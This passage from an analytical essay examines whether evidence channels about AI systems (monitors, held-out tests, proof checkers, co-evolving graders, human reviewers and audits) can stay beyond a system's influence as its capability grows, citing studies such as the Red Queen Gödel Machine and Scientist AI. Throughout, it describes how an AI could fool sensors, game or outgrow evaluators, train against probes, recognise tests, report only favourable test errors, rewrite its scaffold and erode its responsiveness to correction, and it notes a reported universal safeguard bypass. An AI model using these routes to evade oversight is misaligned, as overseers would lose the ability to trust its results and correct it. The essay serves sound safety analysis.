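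| Channel | Paths from the system that remain | Safety facts it can reveal | Who must act | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at a boundary | Fooling the sensor; administering its equipment | Physical effects, such as data leaving | Responders, if the company assigns them | The operator of the equipment |
| Tamper-evident record | False or missing entries | What happened, if something else writes the entries | Nobody, until someone reads it | The owner of the storage |
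| Proof checker | Faults in the checker; influence on the specification | Exactly the property in the specification | Software can reject the update | The administrator of the gate |
| Held-out test | Recognising the test; learning its contents | Behaviour in the situations tested | Release staff, if a pass is compulsory | The company |
| Written reasoning | Choosing what to write; training against the monitor | Plans and motives that the model writes down | Responders, if an alert reaches them | The company, or a change in the model |
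| Internal activations | Training against the probe; changes to the weights | Patterns similar to labelled examples | Responders, if an alert reaches them | The company, or a change in the model |
| Human reviewer | Summaries, persuasion and selective display | Almost anything the reviewer has time to check | Managers, under company rules | The employer |
| Embedded evaluator | AI-prepared records and summaries | Training, monitoring and internal incidents | Usually nobody outside the company | The company |
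| Audit required by law | AI-prepared records and summaries | Whatever the law allows auditors to inspect | The company and its regulator | Lawmakers or courts |

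## Whether a channel can stay external as capability grows

A well-placed sensor or a proof checker is external only against what a system can do at the time someone assesses it. The principle asks for a channel that remains external however capable the system becomes. One argument holds that no evaluator can do this and stay useful:

1. While a system improves, its evaluator either stays fixed or improves too.
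2. If the evaluator stays fixed, the system eventually outgrows it or learns to game it.
3. If the evaluator improves enough to keep up, it becomes coupled to the system, so that each shapes the other.
4. A coupled evaluator is not external.
5. So no evaluator stays both external and adequate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 combines two different failures, and premise 3 holds for only some ways of improving an evaluator.

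### How a fixed evaluator fails

A system has outgrown an evaluator when every new version gets the top score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which AI agents that write research papers improve alongside the AI reviewers that judge them. In one control run, the researchers kept the same reviewer throughout, and by the end it accepted all 75 papers used to score the writer. The writer may have become very good, or it may have learned what the reviewer overlooks. Either way, the reviewer's decisions could no longer show which of two writers was better. In a blog post, the researchers call a fixed test a ceiling, because a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions has nothing left to select once scores reach the maximum.

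Being outgrown is a smaller problem for many safety checks. Suppose a monitor checks whether a coding agent sends data to an unapproved address. If every version passes because none sends data there, the monitor is still useful, however good the agent has become at coding. Gaming threatens both kinds of test.

A fixed test can also become less reliable through reuse. Suppose an agent answers 100 true-or-false questions and sees only its total score. It can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises, so after about 100 attempts it knows every answer. In practice the damage may be smaller. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that found less overfitting to reused tests than worst-case theory predicts. They also describe REUSE, a procedure for deciding which versions to promote that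 limits errors from reuse. In its live experiments, the share of false promotions was zero, compared with up to 20.7 per cent under existing procedures. Such methods keep a fixed test useful for longer, but they can't protect it from a system that obtains the answers some other way.

### Why a more capable system has more ways in

One new action can stop a channel from being external, and a system usually gains actions as it becomes more capable. Growth in capability can therefore only make the channel less external, unless someone strengthens the channel or takes actions away from the system.

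Research on embedded agency explains why the list of possible actions has no obvious end. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and affects it only through the controller, with an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on. Many mathematical models treat an AI system like the game player, with a fixed list of moves and a score that arrives from outside. But a real system and its judge both run on physical hardware. They may share a network, a power supply or a maintenance contractor, and the judge's human staff read messages and can be persuaded. Some physical chain of causes therefore connects the system to every channel, even if nobody has listed it as a possible action.

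It follows that no channel is external against a system that could carry out every physically possible action, but no system can do that. A path may require months of unnoticed work, or equipment the system cannot obtain. Unlike the abstract game player, an embedded system also has finite computing power, leaves traces when it acts, and cannot change the past.

Because of that last limit, an old reference set can be unusually hard to corrupt. Suppose five universities hold copies of mathematical proofs that people graded in 2025. A system built in 2027 cannot change how those people graded the proofs. It could alter the copies, but it would have to alter all five to avoid leaving a mismatch, or else interfere when someone uses them.

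### Frozen weights do not freeze the set of actions

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that freezing a coding agent's weights is not enough to hold it at one capability level, because the agent can rewrite its scaffold (their word for the harness).

Their argument starts from a simple limit. Let $V(z_0)$ be the quality of an agent's first draft, $\eta_t$ the gain from round $t$ of revision, and $B$ the highest quality the agent can reach. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

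$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

If $B$ stays fixed, the gains must shrink towards zero. Suppose the first draft scores 0.4 and the agent can reach at most 0.6. After several rounds its progress flattens, and an auditor might conclude that it has stopped improving. If the agent then builds a tool that raises $B$ to 0.8, it can make further gains with the same weights. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuses the script in later rounds to check patches it could not check before.

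This claim is weaker than saying that frozen weights impose no limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the weights set a final ceiling and that rewriting the scaffold can bring the agent closer to it. They have not proved either assumption or run the experiment they propose, which would hold the model fixed and add tools one at a time. Their data show that gains level off on a public benchmark and across 401 development sessions. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools show the same pattern, so the data do not establish what causes the levelling off.

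Iacob and colleagues provide related evidence from tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. At low reasoning effort, the model passed 68.8 per cent of attempts with a standard harness and 82.1 per cent with a harness that their search had evolved. It passed 83.0 per cent with the standard harness at high effort, so the new harness may mostly have drawn out ability that the weights already contained. A company still has to plan for that extra ability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. A company that has shown that an agent cannot influence its test server should repeat the check whenever the agent's tools change.

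### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is the most developed attempt to let evaluators improve without losing a fixed standard. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the work, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them, including itself. Only the software that runs the search and computes the scores is fixed.

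The search proceeds as follows:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which grades every task agent until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, meta-agents create edited workspaces, and the evaluators in them become challengers. The search tests these on an anchor, a held-out set with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
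4. The search erases every score that depended on the displaced evaluator. It grades old agents again, using their saved work, when it next considers them.
5. It then runs until the following checkpoint. The gaps between checkpoints keep doubling, which limits the cost of grading old work again.

The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of an evaluator's true accuracy. For an evaluator with $S$ right and $F$ wrong verdicts, it is the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 cases scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 0.78. The search ranks the second higher despite its lower raw accuracy because its record is less likely to be due to luck.

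Erasing old scores has a large effect. In a control run that kept them, the agents' ranking barely changed after the switch to a new evaluator.

These evaluators are not external over a whole run under the earlier definition, because the system writes them. They also share components with the agents they judge. In the DeepSWE run, 83 per cent of accepted code changes affected both the coder and its reviewer, as did 90 per cent on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. Iacob and colleagues welcome this overlap because a single edit can improve both, though it also lets a single mistake damage both.

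No meta-agent can edit the anchor's answers or see the results that decide which evaluator takes over. Under Premise 1 of the dilemma, evaluation is a single thing that either changes or doesn't, but this design has a changing evaluator and a fixed check on it. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets metrics and agents' skills evolve together, and according to Iacob and colleagues, it too uses known answers to keep the metrics reliable.

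### Results with and without the system's own grader

In one experiment, the search evolved a grader together with an agent that writes proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Three AI graders, including the one that had evolved with the agent, then scored the best agent's proofs of 20 problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The table compares that agent with a human-engineered proof-writing pipeline and with an agent from a search whose evaluator never changed. The last column is the difference between the other two.

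| Proof writer | Mean from all three graders | Mean without the co-evolved grader | Co-evolved grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen agent | 4.33 | 4.03 | about 4.95 |
| Human-engineered pipeline | 4.07 | 4.08 | about 4.05 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The Red Queen agent outscored the human-engineered pipeline only under the grader it had evolved with. That grader gave full marks to 60 per cent of the agent's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40 and 45 per cent. All three gave full marks to 55 per cent of the pipeline's proofs, so their results differed mainly on the agent's proofs.

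The obvious explanation is that the agent learned to exploit its grader's particular errors, but the grader may instead have correctly given high scores to good proofs that the others scored too low, since it agreed with human marks more often than they did in a separate test. No people marked the new proofs, so neither explanation can be ruled out. The samples are also small, and the three-grader means have standard errors of about 0.4, which is larger than the difference between 4.33 and 4.07.

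The paper-writing result depended less on the system's own judge. Four AI reviewers accepted, on average, 21.8 per cent of papers by a writer from a fixed-evaluator search and 40.5 per cent of papers by the best Red Queen writer. Without the reviewer that evolved in the same run, the averages are about 26 and 44 per cent. But the three remaining reviewers accepted 5, 40 and 86 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers, so these averages are weak evidence of how good the papers were.

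That experiment also exposed a gap in the anchor, which contained only papers written by people and so could not reveal leniency towards AI-written ones. The reviewer that judged the human papers most accurately, at 88 per cent, accepted 45 per cent of them but 64 to 86 per cent of papers by AI writers. So the search collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of those by the Red Queen writers, and was 80 per cent accurate on human papers. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured.

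A rising anchor score did not always mean better judgement of the system's own work either. In the DeepSWE run, the search replaced its code reviewer 11 times. Each of the six reviewers promoted before the final one accepted more than 80 per cent of the coder's failing patches. The final reviewer accepted about 21 per cent of failing patches, but only 35 per cent of those that passed the tests. The best coder appeared after three replacements, when the reviewers were still approving nearly everything.

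Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor both protects and limits their evaluators. Evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased. Even a good anchor keeps them accurate only on the distinctions it contains, and accuracy beyond those has to come from further objectives, such as rejecting previously accepted papers. Premise 2 therefore applies to the anchor too, because the system can outgrow it.

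### Rescoring old versions with new evaluators

When a system and its evaluator change together, two successive scores are not comparable. Suppose version 5 scored 60 with the old evaluator and version 6 scores 70 with the new one. A company that kept a frozen copy of version 5, and also kept the old evaluator, can fill in the other two scores:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 60 | 69 |
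| Version 6 | 61 | 70 |

The system improved by only one point, and the other nine came from a more generous grader. Pu and colleagues warn that graders in self-improving systems may become more permissive while capability stays the same.

The four scores are sometimes harder to interpret. If version 5 scored 60 with both evaluators, and version 6 scored 60 with the old one and 70 with the new, the new evaluator might have detected a real improvement that the old one missed. Or version 6 might have learned the new evaluator's errors. Rescoring can't distinguish these explanations, so the company would need cases with known answers. This is why Pu and colleagues say revised criteria need to be validated separately.

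Papers and proofs can be rescored from saved work. An agent that acts on computers or in the physical world is harder to preserve, because a new evaluator may need to test how it responds to situations it has not faced. The company then needs a runnable copy of the agent, including its weights, harness, tools and test environment, stored where the current system cannot alter it. The company should also score the same version twice with the same evaluator to measure how much results vary by chance. Pu and colleagues describe a benchmark that rescores unchanged agents under matched random settings for this purpose.

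A system that revises its own improvement process also raises the question of whether the new process is better than the old one. Chen and colleagues recommend applying both processes to the same frozen starting system with the same budget, then comparing the successors with an independent test. They found 26 studies that claim a better improvement process, and only 4 of them made this comparison.

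### How small changes to an evaluator add up

A company might try to control an evaluator by approving only small changes to it. Suppose each revision may disagree with its predecessor on at most 2 per cent of cases. Let $E_i$ be the evaluator after $i$ revisions, and $d$ the share of cases on which two evaluators give different verdicts. After 20 revisions,

$$d(E_0, E_{20}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{20} d(E_{i-1}, E_i) \le 20 \times 0.02 = 0.40$$

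With 1,000 cases, each revision could change 20 verdicts. If every revision changes a different 20, then after 20 revisions the evaluator disagrees with the original on 400 cases, although each revision passed its check. This worst case could happen if the system steadily pushes the evaluator towards leniency. If each revision instead changed 20 pass-or-fail verdicts at random, some changes would undo earlier ones, and the expected disagreement would be about 280 cases.

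The remedy is to compare every revision directly with a fixed reference. If the company accepts only revisions that disagree with the original evaluator on at most 2 per cent of cases, the limit stays at 2 per cent however many revisions it makes. However, this preserves most of the original's mistakes. If the original was wrong on 10 per cent of cases, every permitted revision will be wrong on at least 8 per cent. Known correct answers make a better reference than the original's verdicts, since a revision can then correct a mistake without counting as drift.

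Even with known answers, repeated comparison can allow drift if the measurements are imprecise. For the Red Queen's promotion rule, Iacob and colleagues prove that if every candidate's estimated accuracy is within $\eta$ of its true accuracy $Q$, the winner satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_e Q(e) - 2\eta$$

where the maximum is over all the candidates at that checkpoint. If $\eta$ is 1 percentage point, one replacement can lose at most 2 points of accuracy. But if the search makes new estimates each time and compares challengers only with the current evaluator, 20 replacements could in the worst case lose 40. Keeping the original evaluator among the candidates at every checkpoint prevents this, because the same inequality then limits the total loss, compared with the original, to 2 points.

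The reference set also has to be large enough. Suppose a revised evaluator is wrong on 5 per cent of all cases. If the company permits 2 errors in 100 reference cases, the evaluator has about a 12 per cent chance of passing. If the company permits 20 errors in 1,000 cases, it will almost never pass. But more cases of the same type would not have exposed the lenient paper reviewer, because it erred on a kind of paper that the reference set did not include.

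### What "at least one" requires

Even if no evaluator is both external and adequate, as the dilemma implies, the principle requires only one external channel that can change a decision. A test can become quite inaccurate and still do that. In the earlier release example, the test became worthless only once unsafe versions could disguise about 31 per cent of their failures as passes, at which point about 38 per cent of unsafe versions passed.

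That is a real margin, but growth in capability can quickly eliminate it. If the share of unsafe versions that pass doubles with each generation, it goes from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent. The test can still justify a release in the second generation but not in the third.

The principle also does not require the same channel to last. People can build a new one while the old one still works and use the old one to check it, much as Roxanne could use the petrol pump to check a new fuel gauge. An evaluator can also improve without learning from the system, through better instruments, new cases that people have judged, or faults deliberately planted in software to see which tests catch them. Pu and colleagues describe a method of this last kind, TeSearch, which measures tests by how well they detect altered programs. On one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9 per cent of revisions that changed the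 agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the software's existing tests.

An evaluator can therefore keep pace without becoming coupled to the system it judges, so Premise 3 is false as a general claim. Keeping pace is still difficult in practice because people judge new cases slowly, and a company under pressure to keep up will be tempted to let the system write its own tests. If the old channel fails before the new one is ready, the company has no trustworthy way to check the replacement.

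### When checking is easier than producing

A fixed evaluator can judge a much more capable system if checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. Nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. Becoming a thousand times better at finding factors would not help a system get a wrong pair accepted. Proof checkers have the same advantage.

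How easily results can be checked seems to have determined which fields have self-improving systems. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69 per cent improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In their wider count of 55 improvement loops, 53 relied on executable tests, exact answers, simulation or the reproduction of a known result. The models' skill in a field mattered less. Robotic manipulation had a loop although models scored only 12.8 on the survey's capability scale, while history and philosophy had none despite scores comparable to those of fields with loops. In the system that Tan, Sun and colleagues built, none of the three improvement components can write to the evaluator.

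These figures show where developers have found practical checks, which is only indirect evidence that such checks would stay reliable against a stronger system. They are also discouraging for safety, because whether an agent misleads its users or a plan has an acceptable risk is more like a question in law or history than a factoring problem.

Evidence of a fault is often easier to check than evidence that no fault exists. An AI system that claims a program leaks passwords can supply the input that triggers the leak, and a simple test can confirm it. There may be no similarly short evidence that the program never leaks passwords. A limited external checker can therefore remain good at confirming reasons to stop a release long after it has become too weak to establish that a release is safe.

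### Claiming externality only up to a stated level

A company can also limit its claim that a channel is external to systems up to a stated level of capability. Any such claim already has to name the fact and the actions considered. Safe ratings are limited in a similar way. In the United States, a TL-15 rating means only that a safe has resisted an attack with common tools for 15 minutes of working time.

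The company might hire specialists to attack an evidence channel with full knowledge of how it works. Suppose they fail to influence the reading in 800 hours, and the most capable current AI system can manage attacks that would take specialists 100 hours. If that 100-hour figure doubles every six months, AI systems will reach 800 hours in 18 months, so the claim that the channel is external should expire well before then. This calculation assumes that attacks that are hard for people are also hard for AI systems. A system might quickly find a route that no specialist would think of, so the claim should expire with a generous margin.

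Such a claim also requires an upper limit on what the system can do, but a capability test gives only a lower limit if the system recognises that it is being tested. The company might therefore believe that a system is below the stated level when the system has already passed that level.

Limits that do not depend on the system's cooperation are more reliable. The company can record how much computing power it used in training, restrict the system's tools and network access, and limit how long the system runs unsupervised. These limits do not measure capability directly, but each restricts the actions the system can find or carry out. The claim should lapse whenever one of them changes, including when the system gets new tools but keeps the same weights. If the company then cannot show that any consequential channel holds at the new level, the principle requires it to keep the system within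 the old limits until it can show this.

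## Arguments that the principle is insufficient, unnecessary or harmful

A company can keep a system within its old limits only if it can still restrain the system, and reliable evidence does not provide that power. If the company lacks that power, no evidence can change what the company does next.

### When people can no longer correct the system

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that tests of present behaviour don't measure whether people will be able to correct a system later. They call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if it can still take in new human information, such as a correction or a revised goal, after any sequence of self-edits that its controls permit. A correction has to change how the agent decides in general, not just in the case that someone complained about.

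An agent can stop being teachable without resisting anyone. It might discard concepts that do not help its score, such as consent, and then treat corrections about consent as noise. It might also start to reject any self-edit that would make it easier to correct. If it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, it might gradually reduce the weight on corrections. If each of ten self-edits halved that weight, the same correction would move the agent about a thousandth as far as before. A test of its current behaviour might show no change. The agent has an incentive to make such edits because corrections can lower the score it is trying to raise.

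Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small synthetic classification task. One learner stopped training after a fixed number of updates, and another continued to 2.4 times that number. Both then received the same limited correction.

| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Continued past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 | 0.370 |
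| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Improvement per unit of change in the parameters | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The second learner was as accurate as the first but gained about 12 per cent less from the correction. This is weak evidence, since every difference in the last three rows is smaller than the stated error ranges, and neither learner modified itself; one just trained for longer than the other. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy example and put more weight on the consistent direction of the results. They also cite research showing that ordinary neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training.

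The objection holds against anyone who thinks external evidence is enough for safety. But evidence about an unteachable agent is still useful as long as the company can shut the agent down, refuse to release it or go back to an earlier version. Teachability also depends on the principle. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether an agent is still teachable by giving it a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes, and this test is another evidence channel. They add that a rule against edits that reduce teachability means little if the agent can change how the rule is enforced.

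### Undoing a change may not undo its effects

Restoring an earlier version of an agent can fail if the company restores only part of it. Krti Tallam tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent that had a written description of its character and a memory. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited one called for short, decisive answers. While the agent was using the edited description, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent chose which of these exchanges to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

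A second model scored the answers to five tasks, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 originally and 7.0 after the edit and the memory phase. Restoring the description brought it down only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that survived was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The same calculation gives a share of 0.65 for the agent's tendency to act at once and 0.94 for the loss of thoroughness. The agent and the judge in the experiment came from the same family of models, and Tallam presents the experiment as preliminary.

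A second pilot used small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ten tasks and no judge. It measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the unedited agent's answer. Again, most of the change remained after Tallam restored the description, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.80. But the memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, and the edited description alone moved the answers about as far as the restored description with that memory did. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the lasting effect of memory from the effect of giving the model any extra text.

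In both experiments the weights never changed, so restoring the description and clearing the memory would have given the model exactly its original input. A complete rollback is much harder for an agent that has retrained itself, unless the company kept the old weights. The practical danger is an incomplete check, where a file comparison would correctly show that the company had restored the description, and a log the agent couldn't alter could preserve that result, while the agent kept behaving as it had after the edit. Tallam recommends repeating the same behavioural tests over time, and reviewing the agent as often as its deepest changeable part can change.

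### A predictor with no goals

External evidence might seem unnecessary for a system that had no reason to mislead anyone. The most developed proposal for such a system is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a generator suggests hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator gives the probability that a statement is true. Only the estimator has to be neutral; the generator may produce misleading arguments, because it can act only with the estimator's approval.

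Two features are meant to keep the estimator neutral. The first is that its training data is labeled by source. Labeling turns the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" into the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which a model can learn from without adopting Ptolemy's view or aims. The second is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone acts on it. The estimator therefore has no direct way to learn to steer events.

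Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a formal argument. They group all the predictors that training could produce by how well each fits the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

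$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000. The safety case depends on whether the initial share and the increase from training are both small.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. One hidden goal could produce all 10,000 errors. They reply that such a goal would usually show up in the predictor's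 written explanations or as a detectable pattern of errors, but they accept that some internal knowledge may never appear in words.

An outsider would still have to find out whether a particular predictor had turned out as intended. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute $C$ or $R$ in practice, and that a search for dangerous predictors can refute the claim that $R$ is small but cannot establish it. Consequence invariance depends on how the company trained the predictor, so outsiders cannot confirm it from the finished product alone. They would need to inspect the training code and data and learn how the company chose among versions, because keeping the version whose answers had the best effects after release would violate consequence invariance. Outsiders would face the same difficulty with a system that is supposed to have honest values.

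Predictions that influence events create another difficulty. If a trusted predictor gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing, customers may leave their money there and the bank survives, but if it gives 95 per cent, they may withdraw it and the bank fails. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies this freedom to choose between self-fulfilling answers as a plausible route to hidden goals, such as a preference for a more predictable world. Its solution is to return a set of answers without picking one. LawZero's solution is to ask what would happen if the predictor gave each possible answer, then let separate, audited code choose. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

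LawZero's formal guarantee also covers only the predictor. When the system is in use, separate code rejects any answer that would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. With a limit of 0.5, an answer that raises them by 0.4 gets through. If 20 such increases simply added up, the probability of the harm could rise from 0.1 per cent to about 75 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the combined effect of many answers.

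If the design works, a company would still need less evidence, because auditors could concentrate on the training run instead of suspecting every answer. The design could also help supply evidence about other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a software patch, which goes ahead only if the predictor's estimates of the consequences fall within preset safety limits. The paper treats this as complementary to independent verification. Self-modifying agents would probably exist alongside such predictors anyway, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects economic pressure to keep pushing developers towards autonomous systems.

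### A channel that nobody can repair

If nobody may change a test, its mistakes can't be fixed. For example, a locked test suite might wrongly fail every program that uses a new, safer encryption library. A company using the suite would then have to keep the old library or release software without a pass. If its staff got used to ignoring failures, the suite would no longer affect their decisions.

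The principle only bars the system from modifying the channel, so people may still do so. No one can edit an answer key burned into a chip, but a key that only two named reviewers can edit is also outside the system's authority. The reviewers can repair that key, although, as noted earlier, the system may influence the test through them.

Accurate reports and correct repairs can still distort a test if the system chooses which errors to report. Suppose 20 cases in a 1,000-case test suite wrongly fail good code and another 20 wrongly pass bad code. The coding agent reports only the first 20, and engineers confirm and fix them. Every remaining error now favours the agent. This is another example of filtered evidence, and the remedy is for people to also check a random sample of cases.

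Bengio and colleagues keep the predictor's data fixed during a training run and add new observations only for a later run. A company could likewise keep its tests fixed during an evaluation and repair them before the next one.

Tallam's second pilot needed a repair of this kind. Two days before the run, Tallam had recorded a rule that the result must exceed a threshold in both model families. The script that computed the verdict required it in only one. Tallam corrected the script 42 seconds after recording the verdict and disclosed the change. The results passed under either rule, so the repair did not affect the decision. But the rule and its date were stored in a private repository that Tallam controlled, and no neutral service had recorded them before the run, so an outsider had to trust Tallam that the rule came first. A company that repairs its own tests can avoid this problem by lodging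 a copy of the rule with someone else before the run.

### The danger of one narrow test

A company that meets the principle's minimum may feel safer than it should. In the earlier release example, a new version has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the company should deploy it only if that chance is below 9.1 per cent. Suppose an external test detects one kind of danger perfectly but no others, and a quarter of unsafe versions have that kind. Of 1,000 versions, 50 fail and 950 pass, including 150 unsafe ones. A pass lowers the chance that a version is unsafe only to 15.8 per cent, so the company should still not deploy it. A manager who treats the pass as general clearance will release it anyway.

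A test can also be narrow because it covers the wrong version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI, a British government institute, found a universal way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not verify the final configuration before release. Anyone who heard only that a government institute had tested the safeguards could easily have been misled.

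These cases are a reason not to treat one external channel as sufficient, but the principle does not imply that one is. A company can make such misreadings less likely by stating next to each result which version the test covered and which dangers it could not have detected.

### Whoever holds the channel gains power

A person or organisation that controls consequential evidence can block a competitor's product, demand favours in return for a good result or approve something dangerous. Scientist AI would not remove this power, because people would choose its data, its starting assumptions, the harms it screens for and the level of risk it accepts. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could design those starting assumptions or collect the data so that even an honest predictor steers events towards harm. Fornasiere and colleagues think access to the system will need to be restricted and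 regulated, which would give power to whoever grants access.

The problem would remain without an external channel, because the developer would then keep the power. Transformer argues that no leading developer should decide alone whether its own model is safe to release. One answer is to divide custody. Suppose each custodian, independently of the others, has a 10 per cent chance of approving an unsafe release and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a safe one.

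| Rule for release | Chance of approving an unsafe release | Chance of blocking a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three almost eliminates unsafe approvals, but gives each custodian a veto they could abuse. The gains disappear if the custodians are not really independent, for example because the same minister appoints all three. Separating the powers also helps. An auditor may need to read every record without being able to change any, and the people who repair a test need not be the ones who decide on a release.

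### What counts as "the system"

The principle forbids "the system" to modify the channel, but it can be hard to say what the system is. At some companies AI now writes most of the code, and the same tools can help engineers write the next model's tests. "The system" might then mean the model, the whole development process or the company.

| Meaning of "the system" | What stops counting as external | What can still count | Main weakness |
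|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own reports and any test it can influence | Tests by engineers or by other AI models | Overlooks errors shared with copies and earlier versions |
| The development process | Tests written or selected by the same staff and tools | Work by a separate team | Hard to decide where the process ends |
| The company | All internal review | Outside evaluators and regulators | Treats a careful safety team like the model it examines |

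The narrowest meaning of the principle allows a copy of a model to judge that model. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, judge the 135 resulting papers. Astra found that 114 papers failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work the systems had not done. It passed 11 of its own papers, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5, and it took first place. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases.

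Astra may well have written the best papers, and two-thirds agreement does not show that it favoured itself. But the result needs support from a judge that did not compete. Astra checked every paper four times, but repetition would not remove a consistent preference for its own way of working. If "the system" means one running copy of the model, the judge was a separate system, although it could have shared all the competitor's blind spots.

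Defining the system as the development process covers this case, because the judge and the competitor came out of the same process. It also covers the AI tool that writes a test for its own successor. But it may leave a company with very little external evidence, especially if all its teams use the same tools. Defining the system as the whole company also guards against managers who want a particular result. However, if the boundary keeps growing to include everyone the company can influence, nothing will be left outside it and no one could satisfy the principle.

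No single boundary between internal and external evidence suits every decision. An engineer deciding whether to accept an update mainly needs evidence beyond the influence of the model, its copies and the tools built on it. A regulator deciding whether to trust the company's safety claims needs evidence that is also beyond the company's influence. A test run inside the company can therefore be external for the engineer but internal for the regulator, so anyone who calls it external should say whose influence it excludes.

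When people and AI tools both write tests, the company can record who wrote each one. Suppose a new model passes all 800 tests that AI tools wrote but only 150 of the 200 that engineers wrote. Its overall score is 95 per cent, but its score on the human-written tests is 75 per cent. The engineers may have written harder tests, so the gap does not prove that the AI-written ones are lenient. Running both sets on programs with planted faults would help to settle this.
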